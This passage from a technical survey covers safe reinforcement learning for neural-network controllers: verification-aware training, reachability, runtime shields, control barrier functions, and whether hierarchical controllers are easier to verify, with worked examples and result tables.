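If an obstacle extends from a to b along one axis and the computed box extends from l to u, the penalty for overlap is max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0). For an obstacle between 60 and 80 cm and a box between 40 and 65 cm, the penalty is 5 × 40 = 200. If training lowers the box's upper edge to 61 cm, the penalty falls to 40, and below 60 cm it is zero. Training can reduce the penalty by making the policy steer further from the obstacle or by tightening the bounds.

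Computing these penalties for long horizons takes a lot of memory because the combined network gets deeper with every step. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into blocks and use the box at the end of one block as the starting set for the next. Training then only has to calculate changes through the last block. For a 20-step horizon in lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell from 186 seconds to 25.

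### Results on five control problems

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms that don't use a verifier during training. The tasks are following a lane, driving past moving obstacles, and flying a four-rotor drone past obstacles. The drone task has three versions, two of which confine the drone to a vertical plane. The verified horizon in the table is the largest number of steps for which the whole starting region is provably safe.

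| Task | State variables | Verified horizon (steps) | Best baseline horizon (steps) | Average reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

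The new controllers also had no violations in simulations of 500 steps, far beyond the horizons covered by the proofs.

The horizons overstate how much harder the baselines are to verify, because a single cell that fails verification ends a baseline's horizon. In lane following, one baseline has a horizon of seven steps, but 99.8 percent of its starting region is provably safe for 80 steps. In simulation, all five baselines also violated the safety limits from a small share of starting states. No verifier could prove those states safe, so part of the gap in horizons comes from a difference in actual safety.

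The drone with moving obstacles gives better evidence. In simulation, each baseline was safe for 50 steps from more than 99 percent of the starting region. But the verifier could not prove safety for 50 steps from any part of the region for four of the baselines, and it proved this for 57.1 percent of the region for the fifth. For a single controller trained with the new method, it proved this for 96.9 percent. The controllers all perform well in simulation, but how much the verifier could prove about them depended heavily on how they were trained.

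It is less clear which part of the training produced the results. Wu and colleagues tested the effects of dividing the horizon into blocks and using several controllers, but they did not compare gradually lengthening the horizon with training on the full horizon from the start.

### Several controllers for one starting region

Wu and colleagues add more controllers to prove safety for the last few percent of the starting region. After the main training, they group the cells still unproved by type of possible violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle. They then train a copy of the controller for each group, and repeat this until every cell has a controller proved safe for it. At run time, the system looks up its starting state and runs the matching controller to the end.

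| Task | Region proved with one controller | Region proved with several controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 97.6% | 100% |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 96.9% | 100% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 74.7% | 100% |

This gain comes from the system's structure. A lookup table that chooses among low-level controllers is a very simple planner, even though it chooses only once per run. Lane following needed one controller, the vehicle and the drone with moving obstacles needed two each, and the drone with fixed obstacles needed four. Without the extra controllers, a quarter of the region in the hardest task had no proof. The best-known example of verification-aware training for longer horizons therefore also supports the view that hierarchy helps.

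The lookup table avoids most of the difficulties of other hierarchies. The controllers never hand over to one another, so the proofs don't need entry or exit regions between them. For the same reason, dividing the starting region doesn't shorten the horizon, so each proof still has to cover all K steps.

### Training certificates on the verifier's bounds

Certificates avoid the need to analyze long horizons. But the usual training on counterexamples, which Mandal and colleagues used for the docking spacecraft, removes only the violations that the search finds. The bounds can remain loose even when no violations are left.

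Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds instead. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, whose value must fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step from any state where V is below a threshold. These states form a region of attraction, from which the system always converges to its goal.

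Training computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states, rather than checking individual states, and adjusts both networks to push this bound down to zero. If the bound for a box is still positive, the method cuts the box in half along the variable that lowers the training loss the most, so only the difficult parts of the state space are divided into many small boxes. An additional term rewards a large region of attraction, since otherwise training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

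Shi and colleagues used the same network architectures and verifier as the best earlier method, which trains on counterexamples, so differences in the results come mainly from training. The table shows their results for two drones that have to hover in a vertical plane. The second drone has to estimate its state from four distances measured by laser.

| System | Training method | Training time | Verification time | Volume of certified region |
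|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, exact state | Counterexamples | 8 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| Drone, exact state | Bounds | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
| Drone, laser | Counterexamples | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 0.0000000067 |
| Drone, laser | Bounds | 2 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.0000011 |

The certified regions are 16 and 164 times larger, and the proofs still take much less time. For the first drone, however, training takes so much longer that the total time is slightly higher than before.

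Part of the speed comes from the boxes rather than the networks. By the end of training, the first drone's state space was divided into 29 million boxes, and the verifier started from these instead of dividing the space again. Without them, the proof for the first drone took 144 seconds, still far less than 1.1 hours. For the laser-guided drone, the verifier didn't finish within 12 hours, although the region it had to verify was 164 times larger than the earlier one.

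### Choosing where to train

Counterexamples are still useful if training already has a good starting point. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) obtain such a starting point from a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is zero at the goal and rises towards 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. One such function adds up the system's distance from the goal over its entire future path and compresses the total to a value between 0 and 1. The value is 1 for any state from which the system never reaches the goal.

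In the first stage, Li and colleagues train a controller and an approximation of W. They sample some training states from inside the current estimate of the region and others from near or beyond its edge. The region can collapse if too few states come from inside, and nothing drives it to grow if too few come from outside. The method also simulates trajectories and extends the training area to include every state that successful ones pass through. In the second stage, the method searches for counterexamples and trains on them while keeping the shape of W nearly the same.

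Li and colleagues removed parts of this procedure to test which ones matter. The table gives the success rates for a cart that has to balance a pole. All versions extend the training area.

| Training | Formal proof | Search finds no counterexample | Sampled trajectories converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
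| Both stages, chosen training states | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the most informative. After the first stage, every sampled trajectory from the claimed region reaches the goal, but no proof succeeds until the controller has also trained on counterexamples. The two rows of zeros are less informative about verifiability because those controllers also failed in simulation, which means their claimed regions were wrong.

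With both stages, the certified region for the cart was about 330 times larger than the one that Li and colleagues obtained with the method of Shi and colleagues. However, the proof took 21 hours, whereas Shi and colleagues report less than three seconds for their own, smaller region. Li and colleagues also treat motion as continuous, while Shi and colleagues treat it as a series of steps. For the planar drone, even the full procedure did not formally prove convergence. After 58 hours, the verifier had proved only that the drone cannot leave a certain region.

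### Training for narrow reachable sets

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) makes the reachable set part of the training objective. Its tool computes sets for many starting states at once on a graphics processor. Between steps, it records how the state variables depend on each other, which would be lost if it reduced each set to a box. The training loss is the ordinary error plus λ·log(1 + V), where V is the total width of the computed sets over the horizon and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm prevents a few very large sets from dominating training.

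Unlike Wu and colleagues' penalty, this one doesn't depend on where the obstacles are, so the same network can work for tasks with different obstacles. But it also penalises wide sets where they would do no harm.

Shen and Chou trained networks for a drone and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Their training produced much narrower computed sets than ordinary training did, with only a slight decline in performance. For the drone's controller, the median computed set had 1.9 times the volume of a set estimated from sampled trajectories. When they extended the horizon fivefold, this ratio rose to 18.6, and the computed set became infinitely large for 42 percent of the trajectories. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced these figures to 6.2 and 24 percent. Training can therefore slow the growth of the computed set, but the set still becomes large over a long enough horizon.

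### Policies that are easy to analyse

Another option is to choose a kind of policy that is easy to verify before training begins. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divide the state space into a grid and train a network to assign a linear formula to each cell. In one cell of their example with two state variables, the formula is approximately

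action = −0.17 − 1.74·x₁ − 1.82·x₂.

The network receives only the cell as input, so every state in a cell has the same formula. After training, Tian and colleagues read off all the formulas and verify those, so they don't need to approximate the network. They report proofs up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, with comparable performance. If every state variable is divided, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The verifier must also consider several formulas when a reachable set overlaps several cells.

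Trainify, a framework that some of the same researchers published in 2022, assigns one fixed action to each cell. If verification fails, it divides the cells further and trains again. On six classic control tasks, it produced verified controllers with no loss of reward compared with conventional training.

Programmatic policies replace the network with a short program, such as a decision tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate networks and proved that one of them never loses a toy version of Pong. Tian and colleagues object that such a tree is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the original network. This matters only if the network remains in control, because the proof applies to the system in use when the tree chooses the actions, although the tree may perform worse than the network.

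All of these methods change the form of the policy as well as its training. Tian and colleagues' grid resembles a hierarchy, because a simple rule selects one of many small controllers at every step. Results from these methods are therefore weaker evidence for the effect of training alone than the comparison by Shi and colleagues, which kept the architecture the same.

### The costs of training for verification

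The loss of reward varies widely by task. In lane following, Wu and colleagues' controller earned 44 percent less than the best baseline, possibly because they added a large penalty for unsafe states in that task. In the three-dimensional drone task it earned 16 percent less, and in the other three tasks it came within 3 percent of the best baseline or exceeded it.

Training on a verifier's bounds also requires a model of the system that the verifier can analyse, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only a simulator or the real system. Wu and colleagues approximate each vehicle with a network of two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, and their guarantees cover this approximation. To extend the guarantees to the real vehicle, they would also have to bound the approximation error at every step. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known. Where Shen and Chou use a learned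 model, their guarantees apply to that model, and they suggest adding measured limits on its error.

The systems are also small. Shi and colleagues' controllers have eight neurons per layer. For a pendulum with two state variables, the certified region fills 88 percent of the area they wanted to cover, but for the drone with six it fills about 1 percent. Some of this drop is geometric, because a rounded region fills less of the surrounding box as the number of variables increases. Wu and colleagues' longest proof for the drone in three dimensions covers 15 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 0.3 seconds of flight. Shen and Chou took a fifth of a second to compute reachable sets for six linked drones with 72 state variables, but that experiment tested the speed of their tool and did not involve training for verification.

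Sensors add another difficulty. The laser-guided drone of Shi and colleagues has four rays, and the proof depended on reusing the boxes from training. The racing car has 21 rays, whose readings can jump near a corner. Training can make a network less sensitive to these jumps, but it can't remove them.

### Training both levels of a hierarchy

Mandal et al., Žikelić et al. and Ivanov et al. all shaped their low-level controllers to suit a proof, but none of their planners learned from a verifier's bounds.

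Shen and Chou come closest to training both levels. Their planner chooses a sequence of actions, and a neural controller that runs at a higher rate carries it out. They train the planner's world model and the low-level controller to produce narrow reachable sets. The planner samples many possible sequences, predicts their outcomes and penalises those whose reachable sets are unsafe or too large, so it is not a trained policy. On a real robot arm it did this about ten times a second. The method computes separate reachable sets for the plan and for the low-level controller. To combine them into one guarantee, engineers would need a contract like those of Mazo and colleagues, which limits how far the robot may stray from the plan.

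Training a learned planner in the same way raises a new problem because the choice among low-level controllers is discrete. A small change in the planner's weights usually has no effect, but occasionally it changes the entire subsequent path. A possible solution, based on the penalty on unstable neurons, is to penalise the planner for choosing different controllers for neighbouring states, except where a switch is necessary. For the racing car, this could reduce how often the verifier has to follow two controllers at once. None of the methods described here does this, so there is no direct evidence on how much easier a hierarchy would be to verify if both levels had learned from a verifier.

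## The view that safety should be enforced while the controller runs

A third group of researchers puts a small component between the controller and the motors, and verifies that component instead of the learned networks. If they prove that it never lets an unsafe action through, the system is safe whatever the networks compute. Developers can then use networks of any size, train them for reward alone, and retrain them without repeating the proof.

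Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a strong version of this argument. Their shield consists of linear controllers, which multiply the state by a fixed matrix to get the action. If the system is also linear, each step of the reachable set is a matrix multiplication plus bounded noise, with no network to bound. The method works as follows:

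1. Generate many linear controllers with a standard design method, varying the assumed costs and dynamics.
2. Search for a schedule that picks one of them every k steps. For each candidate, compute the reachable sets and a lower bound on the probability of being safe at each step.
3. Keep the schedule with the highest total. If every bound equals 1, the schedule is proved safe for the whole horizon.
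4. While the neural network drives, predict where its next action could lead. If the result lies inside the schedule's verified sets or the starting region, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the schedule's action.

They report verifying systems with more than 800 state variables, while no system in the ARCH-COMP category has more than twelve. The comparison favors the shield, because the competition includes nonlinear systems such as the pendulum, which are harder to verify. Still, the verification effort no longer depends on the network. The shield is itself a small hierarchical controller, with the schedule as its planner, and it is easy to verify because every part is linear.

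### Shields for finite models

When the system has finitely many states, a shield can be computed without designing a backup controller by hand:

1. Start with all states that don't violate the safety property.
2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
4. At run time, permit only actions whose possible next states all lie in the remaining set.

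The second step removes states that look safe but from which failure can no longer be avoided, such as a car at full speed just before a wall. Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, so a system that starts in the set can stay there forever. The procedure requires the possible next states, but not their probabilities.

### Control barrier functions

For continuous motion, a control barrier function does a similar job. Unlike the certificates that researchers verify before deployment, it doesn't assume a fixed controller. It is a function b of the state that is at least zero on a chosen set of safe states. If the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a, where a is the action, then every safe state must have an available action that satisfies

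∇b(s) · (f(s) + g(s)·a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which b changes. The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing, so b may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. A system that always satisfies the inequality therefore never leaves the set.

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at speed v, is d metres away, and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/8, so a suitable barrier function is b = d − v²/8, the distance to spare. With α(b) = b and acceleration a, the inequality becomes

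a ≤ 4·(b/v − 1).

At 2 metres per second the stopping distance is half a metre, which gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | Distance to spare, b | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4 m | +4 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1 m | −2 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −3 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value, −2 m/s². The limit never falls below −4 m/s², so the brakes can always achieve it. A real controller acts at intervals, so it needs an extra margin. At this speed, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 20 cm.

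Distance alone doesn't work as b, because braking immediately changes only the speed, not the distance. A common remedy applies the inequality twice, first to the distance and then to the resulting limit on speed. With the simplest settings, this requires a ≤ d − 2v. A car 6 metres from the wall and travelling at 6 m/s would then have to brake at 6 m/s², which it can't do, even though full braking would stop it in 4.5 metres. A badly chosen barrier can therefore leave the filter with no permitted action in a state that is still safe.

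### Enforcing on actions or on options

In a hierarchical controller, the shield can check every action or only the planner's choice of option. A shield on actions catches mistakes from both levels, but it may interrupt an option partway through. The option then takes longer or ends in a different state, and the planner's value estimates are no longer accurate. A shield on options can reject an option while others are still available, but it doesn't intervene once the option has started.

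An option-level shield must therefore know the chance that an option violates safety before it ends. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, define the safety of option o in state s as the average, over all possible runs, of the product of the safety probabilities of its steps. It satisfies

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ],

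where β is the option's stopping rule and s′ is the next state. If the option stops in s′, no further risk counts. If it continues, the remaining steps must be safe too.

This quantity is much harder to bound than the safety of one step because it depends on every state the option might pass through and on when it stops. Small errors also compound. If the probability that each step is safe drops from 99 to 98 percent, the probability that a 20-step option is safe drops from about 82 to 67 percent. A worst-case bound would require computing the low-level controller's reachable set over the option's whole duration, which shielding was supposed to avoid.

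### A barrier beneath a learned planner

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) enforces safety on each action. In simulated traffic, a learned planner chooses one of five skills for each vehicle: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left or change lane right. The low-level network then sets the parameters of a small optimisation problem, including the shape of α, and the solution gives the steering and acceleration. The problem includes barrier inequalities for nearby vehicles, obstacles and road edges. Training can adjust the parameters to improve the reward but can't remove these inequalities.

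They tested the method with 15 to 40 vehicles in five scenes from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road. The baselines are flat learning methods without barriers. The last two columns show results for the method with one level of the hierarchy replaced.

| Scene | Best baseline | Full method | Planner picks skills at random | Linear low-level controller without barriers |
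|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |

Most vehicles arrive even when skills are chosen at random, so the low level provides much of the safety. The learned planner also improves progress, reducing the average travel time divided by the success rate from 923 steps to 241 at the bottleneck. The barriers don't always make the vehicles slower than the baselines, but at the roundabout the full method takes 403 steps by this measure, compared with 333 for the fastest baseline.

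The last column overstates the effect of the barriers because that test replaced the whole low-level controller. In a milder test, the controller randomly ignored the road-edge constraints half the time, and success fell to between 0.55 and 0.92. Ahmad and colleagues also tried a flat policy, which never succeeded, but it had penalties for unsafe behaviour instead of barriers. The traffic results therefore don't separate the benefit of hierarchy from the benefit of the barriers.

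The barriers use a simplified model of the vehicle, so safety is proved only for that model. The proof also requires that the inequalities hold at the start and that the vehicle can satisfy them at every later step. Because the simulator has its own physics engine, the success rates in the table are observations that the proof does not guarantee.

### A shield on the planner's choice

Ascari and colleagues leave the low-level controllers unchanged and adjust the planner. They multiply the planner's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If two equally likely options are 90 and 10 percent safe, the adjusted planner picks them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This lowers the chance of a violation from 50 to 18 percent, though the planner can still pick the dangerous option.

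A second network, the critic, learns the safety estimates from experience by a method like Q-learning. It needs a safety score for each step, which comes from a short logic program about the neighbouring cells, but no model of how the system moves. Ascari and colleagues prove that if an option can last at most N steps, repeating the exact recursion N times gives the correct values from any starting guess. The theorem doesn't bound the error of a trained critic, so the safety of the whole system is observed but not proved.

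The tests use LogiCity, a simulated grid city, with four ready-made options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. On the larger map, the short route is unsafe during school hours, and a military zone is always forbidden. Only two of the other methods, both of which also use options, learned to reach the goal consistently. One has no safety mechanism, and the other penalises violations with an adjustable weight. A critic trained alongside the planner cut violations by 87 percent compared with the first and 83 percent compared with the second. In tuning runs, the penalty method committed about 770 violations over 500,000 steps, so an 83 percent cut would leave roughly 130. A critic trained beforehand brought the count close to zero, though this figure probably leaves out violations that occurred while collecting its training data.

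The results from the large map are little help in deciding where to put the shield, because controllers that choose single actions failed there with or without one. On the smaller map, both kinds of controller learned nearly optimal behaviour. Each step on that map has a 30 percent chance of repeating the previous action, so a late attempt to brake can fail. Compared with a shield on single actions, the option shield reduced violations by 75 percent with a critic trained during learning and by 98 percent with one trained beforehand. But the action-level shield looked only one step ahead, and one that looked further might have done as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence for looking further ahead than for checking options instead of actions.

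### Shields for teams

A shield can also fail because safety depends on what other agents do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent's shield must account for anything the other might do, both agents can only choose 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

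The method searches for such promises before training. It lists combinations with one promise per agent and keeps those whose promises together imply the safety property. It then runs the deletion procedure for finite models, but keeps a state only if each agent can have its own list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices from those lists is safe. During training, a selection rule switches among the certified combinations between episodes, based on the team's reward. The method's structure comes from the promises, since no planner chooses options.

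In one of the six test tasks, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs to the goal. The runner must always have a way back. Ordinary shields must allow for a door-holder walking away, so they keep the runner out of the doorways and block the task. A contract that requires the holders to stay until the runner arrives lets the runner use the doorways. In the warehouse and route-planning tasks, no ordinary shield for separate agents exists.

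The proof guarantees safety in every case, including during training, provided that the finite model includes every transition that can really occur. In the reward curves, learners with contracts earn more than those with ordinary shields, where those are available, and come close to a shielded learner with central control. The tasks are small, with two or three agents on grids such as 5 by 5, but the search can be large. For a line of cars keeping safe gaps, the search considered 12,001 combinations and certified 22. In the door task it considered only two, so people had already done most of the work of finding the promise.

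### A hierarchy of checks and fallbacks

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) apply hierarchy to the verification scheme and leave the learned policy flat. Their test is a simulated race in which a drone must overtake another without entering its downwash. At each step, the system chooses among four modes:

1. If the drone is already in the target region, a model-based controller keeps it there.
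2. If the state lies in a region certified with sampled trajectories, the learned policy flies.
3. Otherwise, the system tests the policy on samples from a ball around the nearest point of that region's boundary. It shrinks the ball until no sample fails, and lets the policy fly if the drone is inside.
4. If both checks fail, the model-based controller steers towards a certified region.

The guarantee is statistical. For a risk ε and a chance 1 − β that the certificate is valid, the formula requires (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1) samples, or 158 for a risk of 0.1 and 99.9 percent confidence. But the first certificate limits the share of all sampled states that are both unsafe and certified. At a risk of 0.1, if it certifies only a fifth of the states, up to half of those could be unsafe within the bound. The probabilities also apply to the states sampled for verification, which may differ from those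 the drone encounters in a race.

From 500 starting states, the combined system succeeded more often than either the learned policy or the model-based controller alone, so the certificates were useful for choosing which of the two should control the flight. The last mode has no guarantee, and it ran in 38 percent of steps in the timing tests. Each step took an average of 126 milliseconds to compute on a powerful desktop computer, which is too slow for a controller that has to act every 100 milliseconds.

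### What a shield needs and what it leaves open

Critics object that a shield depends on an accurate model. If the car in the braking example can brake at only 3 m/s², the filter still treats half a metre from the wall as a safe distance at 2 m/s, and the car hits the wall at 1 m/s. Defenders can reply that verifying the network before deployment also requires a model. Engineers can also allow for errors in the model, as Xiong and Jagannathan do by treating them as bounded noise. A larger allowance makes the shield intervene earlier and more often.

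A shield also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. A car on an empty road can brake, but the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues can only steer, so its fallback would have to keep it clear of the walls indefinitely, and someone would have to prove that it does. The fallback can be simpler than the learned network and need not be fast, which makes the proof easier. But the shield would also have to work out the car's position from laser readings, which is what made the racing-car proof so slow. Ascari and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming noiseless sensors.

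A shield can stop the controller from completing its task, as the door example shows. Training with the shield on helps, because the policy learns what it can achieve within the limits. The choice of limits also matters. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed the low-level parameters at extreme values instead of learning them, no vehicle succeeded in four of the five scenes.

Even a perfect shield usually guarantees only that nothing bad happens. In LogiCity, for example, standing still always counts as safe. Ahmad and colleagues add a condition that moves each vehicle towards completing its skill, but the optimisation may violate this condition when it conflicts with safety. Smith and colleagues certify that the drone both reaches its target and avoids danger, though only statistically.

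In a hierarchy, a shield leaves half of each contract unproved. It can keep the car off the walls, but the car must also reach the entry region of the next low-level controller. Because the shield changes the actions, a proof that the car arrives has to cover the low-level controller and the shield together. An option that normally finishes in 20 steps may run out of time if the shield keeps slowing the car down.

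## Is a hierarchy easier to verify than a single network?

Supporters of hierarchy and supporters of verification-aware training disagree about whether a divided policy is easier to verify than one well-trained network. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner*, argue that some tasks need a hierarchy because safety requires very different behaviour in nearly identical situations, which a single network can't provide.

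The main example is a car turning left across oncoming traffic. At t = 6 seconds, it is about 60 metres from the junction and moving at 10.5 metres per second. Its path crosses another car's between 4.5 and 14 metres into the junction, and the other car will be there from t = 14 to t = 16. The first car can safely keep its speed and clear this stretch at about t = 13.1, or brake and wait, but doing something in between may be unsafe.

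### Why a continuous controller can't do both

Suppose a single network sets the car's acceleration every half second, and the car yields from some starting positions and goes first from others. It must then crash from some position in between:

1. The output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with its input, so a small enough change in the car's state changes the acceleration only slightly.
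2. The acceleration stays constant until the next decision, so the state at the end of each half second changes continuously with the state at its beginning.
3. After 18 of these periods, the car's position at t = 15 is therefore a continuous function of its starting position.
4. At that moment, a car that yields is short of 4.5 metres, and a car that went first is past 14 metres.
5. A continuous function can't go from below 4.5 to above 14 without taking every value in between. Some starting position therefore puts the car at 9 metres, in the path of the other car.

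The same holds with more state variables, because a continuous function maps a connected set (one in a single piece) to a connected set. The reachable set at a given moment therefore can't split into two parts with the obstacle between them.

Liu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to prove that the reachable set cannot split. If it split at some step, some states arbitrarily close together just before the split would end up a fixed distance apart just after it. The network's output would have to jump, which is impossible if its Lipschitz constant is finite, as it always is for networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons.

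The constant also limits how narrow the dangerous band of starting positions can be. If moving the start by one metre moves the car's position at t = 15 by at most K metres, the band is at least 9.5/K metres wide, because the shared stretch is 9.5 metres long.

The toy car shows the effect. Suppose an obstacle 60 cm wide stands on the centre line, two seconds ahead. The controller now steers away from the centre, with π(e) = +L·e, so each step multiplies the offset by 1 + 0.1L. The car hits the obstacle if its offset is still below 30 cm after 20 steps. The table assumes that starting offsets are spread evenly within 5 cm of the centre line.

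| L | Width of the band of starts that crash | Share of random starts that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 cm | 89% |
| 2 | 1.6 cm | 16% |
| 5 | 0.18 mm | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.0006 mm | about 1 in 175,000 |

A more sensitive controller crashes less often, and its crashes are harder to find by testing, but some always remain. It is also harder to verify because its reachable sets spread faster. When the toy car steered back to the centre, this spread came from verifier error. Here the true reachable set also spreads, because the cars must end up on both sides of the obstacle.

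The argument doesn't apply to a controller that always yields. Liu and colleagues accept that such a controller can be safe but consider it inefficient. They also claim that dense enough sampling would reveal a crash for any other ordinary network. This claim is too strong because it holds only for networks that yield from some starting states and go first from others within the same connected set.

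For some tasks, always passing an obstacle on the same side doesn't make a continuous policy safe. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) considers starting states that form a ring around an obstacle, with a goal region away from it. Under a continuous policy, the ring remains a closed loop as the system moves. To end inside the goal region, the loop would have to cross the obstacle, so no continuous policy is safe from every start. When the starting states don't surround the obstacle, a continuous policy can be safe by always passing on the same side, though some detours will be long.

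### The left turn and the merge

Liu and colleagues compared a single network with a hierarchy on two driving tasks, a left turn and a highway merge. For the left turn, the hierarchy has a planner and one network each for stopping, yielding and proceeding. In the merge, a truck is about 24 metres behind the car and moving at about the same speed. The car must get far enough ahead of the truck or drop far enough behind it before the slip road ends, so the hierarchy has one network for proceeding and one for yielding.

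Every network, including the single one, has two hidden layers of ten neurons and was trained on the same example trajectories, which follow the norms of human driving. None was trained by reinforcement learning, so the results concern the controller's structure and don't directly show whether a hierarchy trained that way is easier to verify.

To verify the hierarchy, the method first bounds the planner's output to find every behaviour the planner might choose from the current set of states. It then computes a reachable set for each behaviour and takes the union. To limit the overestimate, it repeatedly cuts the set into cells, verifies each cell for a few steps and merges the results.

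| Task | Controller | Starting positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Single network | Car 60.4 to 60.3 m before the junction | Unsafe, crashes found by sampling |
| Left turn | Hierarchy | Car 64.35 to 64.05 m before the junction | Proved safe |
| Left turn, changing prediction | Hierarchy | Car 60.0 to 59.7 m before the junction | Proved safe |
| Merge | Single network | Truck 24.5 to 23.5 m behind | Analysis stopped because of growing errors |
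| Merge | Hierarchy | Truck 24.5 to 23.5 m behind | Proved safe |

In the version with a changing prediction, the car first predicts that the other car will be in its path at some time between t = 13 and t = 21, and gradually narrows this window to between t = 20 and t = 21.

Liu and colleagues simulated the single network's left turn from 100, then 10,000, then a million starting states, and found crashes only as the number increased. A hundred safe runs would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 3 percent of starting states lead to a crash.

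The left turn is good evidence that the hierarchy is safer, but not that it is easier to verify. The single network crashed in simulation, so it was unsafe, and the verifier was correct not to prove it safe.

The merge comes closer to testing verifiability, because the analysis of the single network broke down there. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a very large Lipschitz constant, but they don't report their networks' constants. If the single network yields from some states in this starting set and proceeds from others, the connectedness argument implies that it is also unsafe, and a better verifier would only have confirmed that.

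### A single network can switch too

The theorem does not apply to the hierarchy because its planner chooses one of three discrete behaviours. The planner's network is continuous like any other, but a small change in its output can switch the chosen behaviour. A flat policy can also include a discontinuity.

Zou and colleagues train such a policy with reinforcement learning. Their network outputs several candidate actions, each with a weight, and the policy takes the one with the largest weight. The action jumps when a different candidate's weight becomes the largest. The weights work somewhat like a planner, but the same network produces both the weights and the actions, and the policy chooses again at every step.

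Zou and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to drive around an obstacle on its path. They started it on the centre line and one centimetre to either side. The policy with the switch steered clearly to one side, while a continuous policy drove too straight and violated the safety limits. Earlier tests from random starting states had not revealed the problem, and the two policies had earned similar rewards. The result was the same for a mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second, which hit the obstacle from a central start under the continuous policy but avoided it from every tested start under the policy with the switch. Zou and colleagues did not formally verify either policy.

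However, a hard switch can make a policy fail under arbitrarily small measurement errors. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a flat policy that chooses among five sideways speeds while a vehicle drives towards an obstacle. The policy learned to pass on the left from the left half of the road and on the right from the right half. With a small error in the measured position, a vehicle starting near the middle drove straight into the obstacle. Whenever the error put the measured position on the wrong side of the dividing line, the policy steered the vehicle back towards that line, and these corrections cancelled out.

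To fix this, they train two policies for two overlapping regions, one for each side. The vehicle keeps using its current policy until it leaves that policy's region, so a small measurement error in the overlap no longer changes its direction. This delayed switching is called hysteresis. The two policies and the switching rule form a small hierarchy, with two low-level controllers and a planner that stores its last choice. For hand-designed controllers, *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that switching with hysteresis between a controller that avoids an obstacle and one that heads for the target keeps the vehicle safe and brings it to the target.

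The theorem therefore supports switching rather than hierarchy as such. But the vehicle also has to stick with its choice, which a planner can easily ensure. In the first left-turn proof and in the merge, Liu and colleagues assume that their planner chooses only once.

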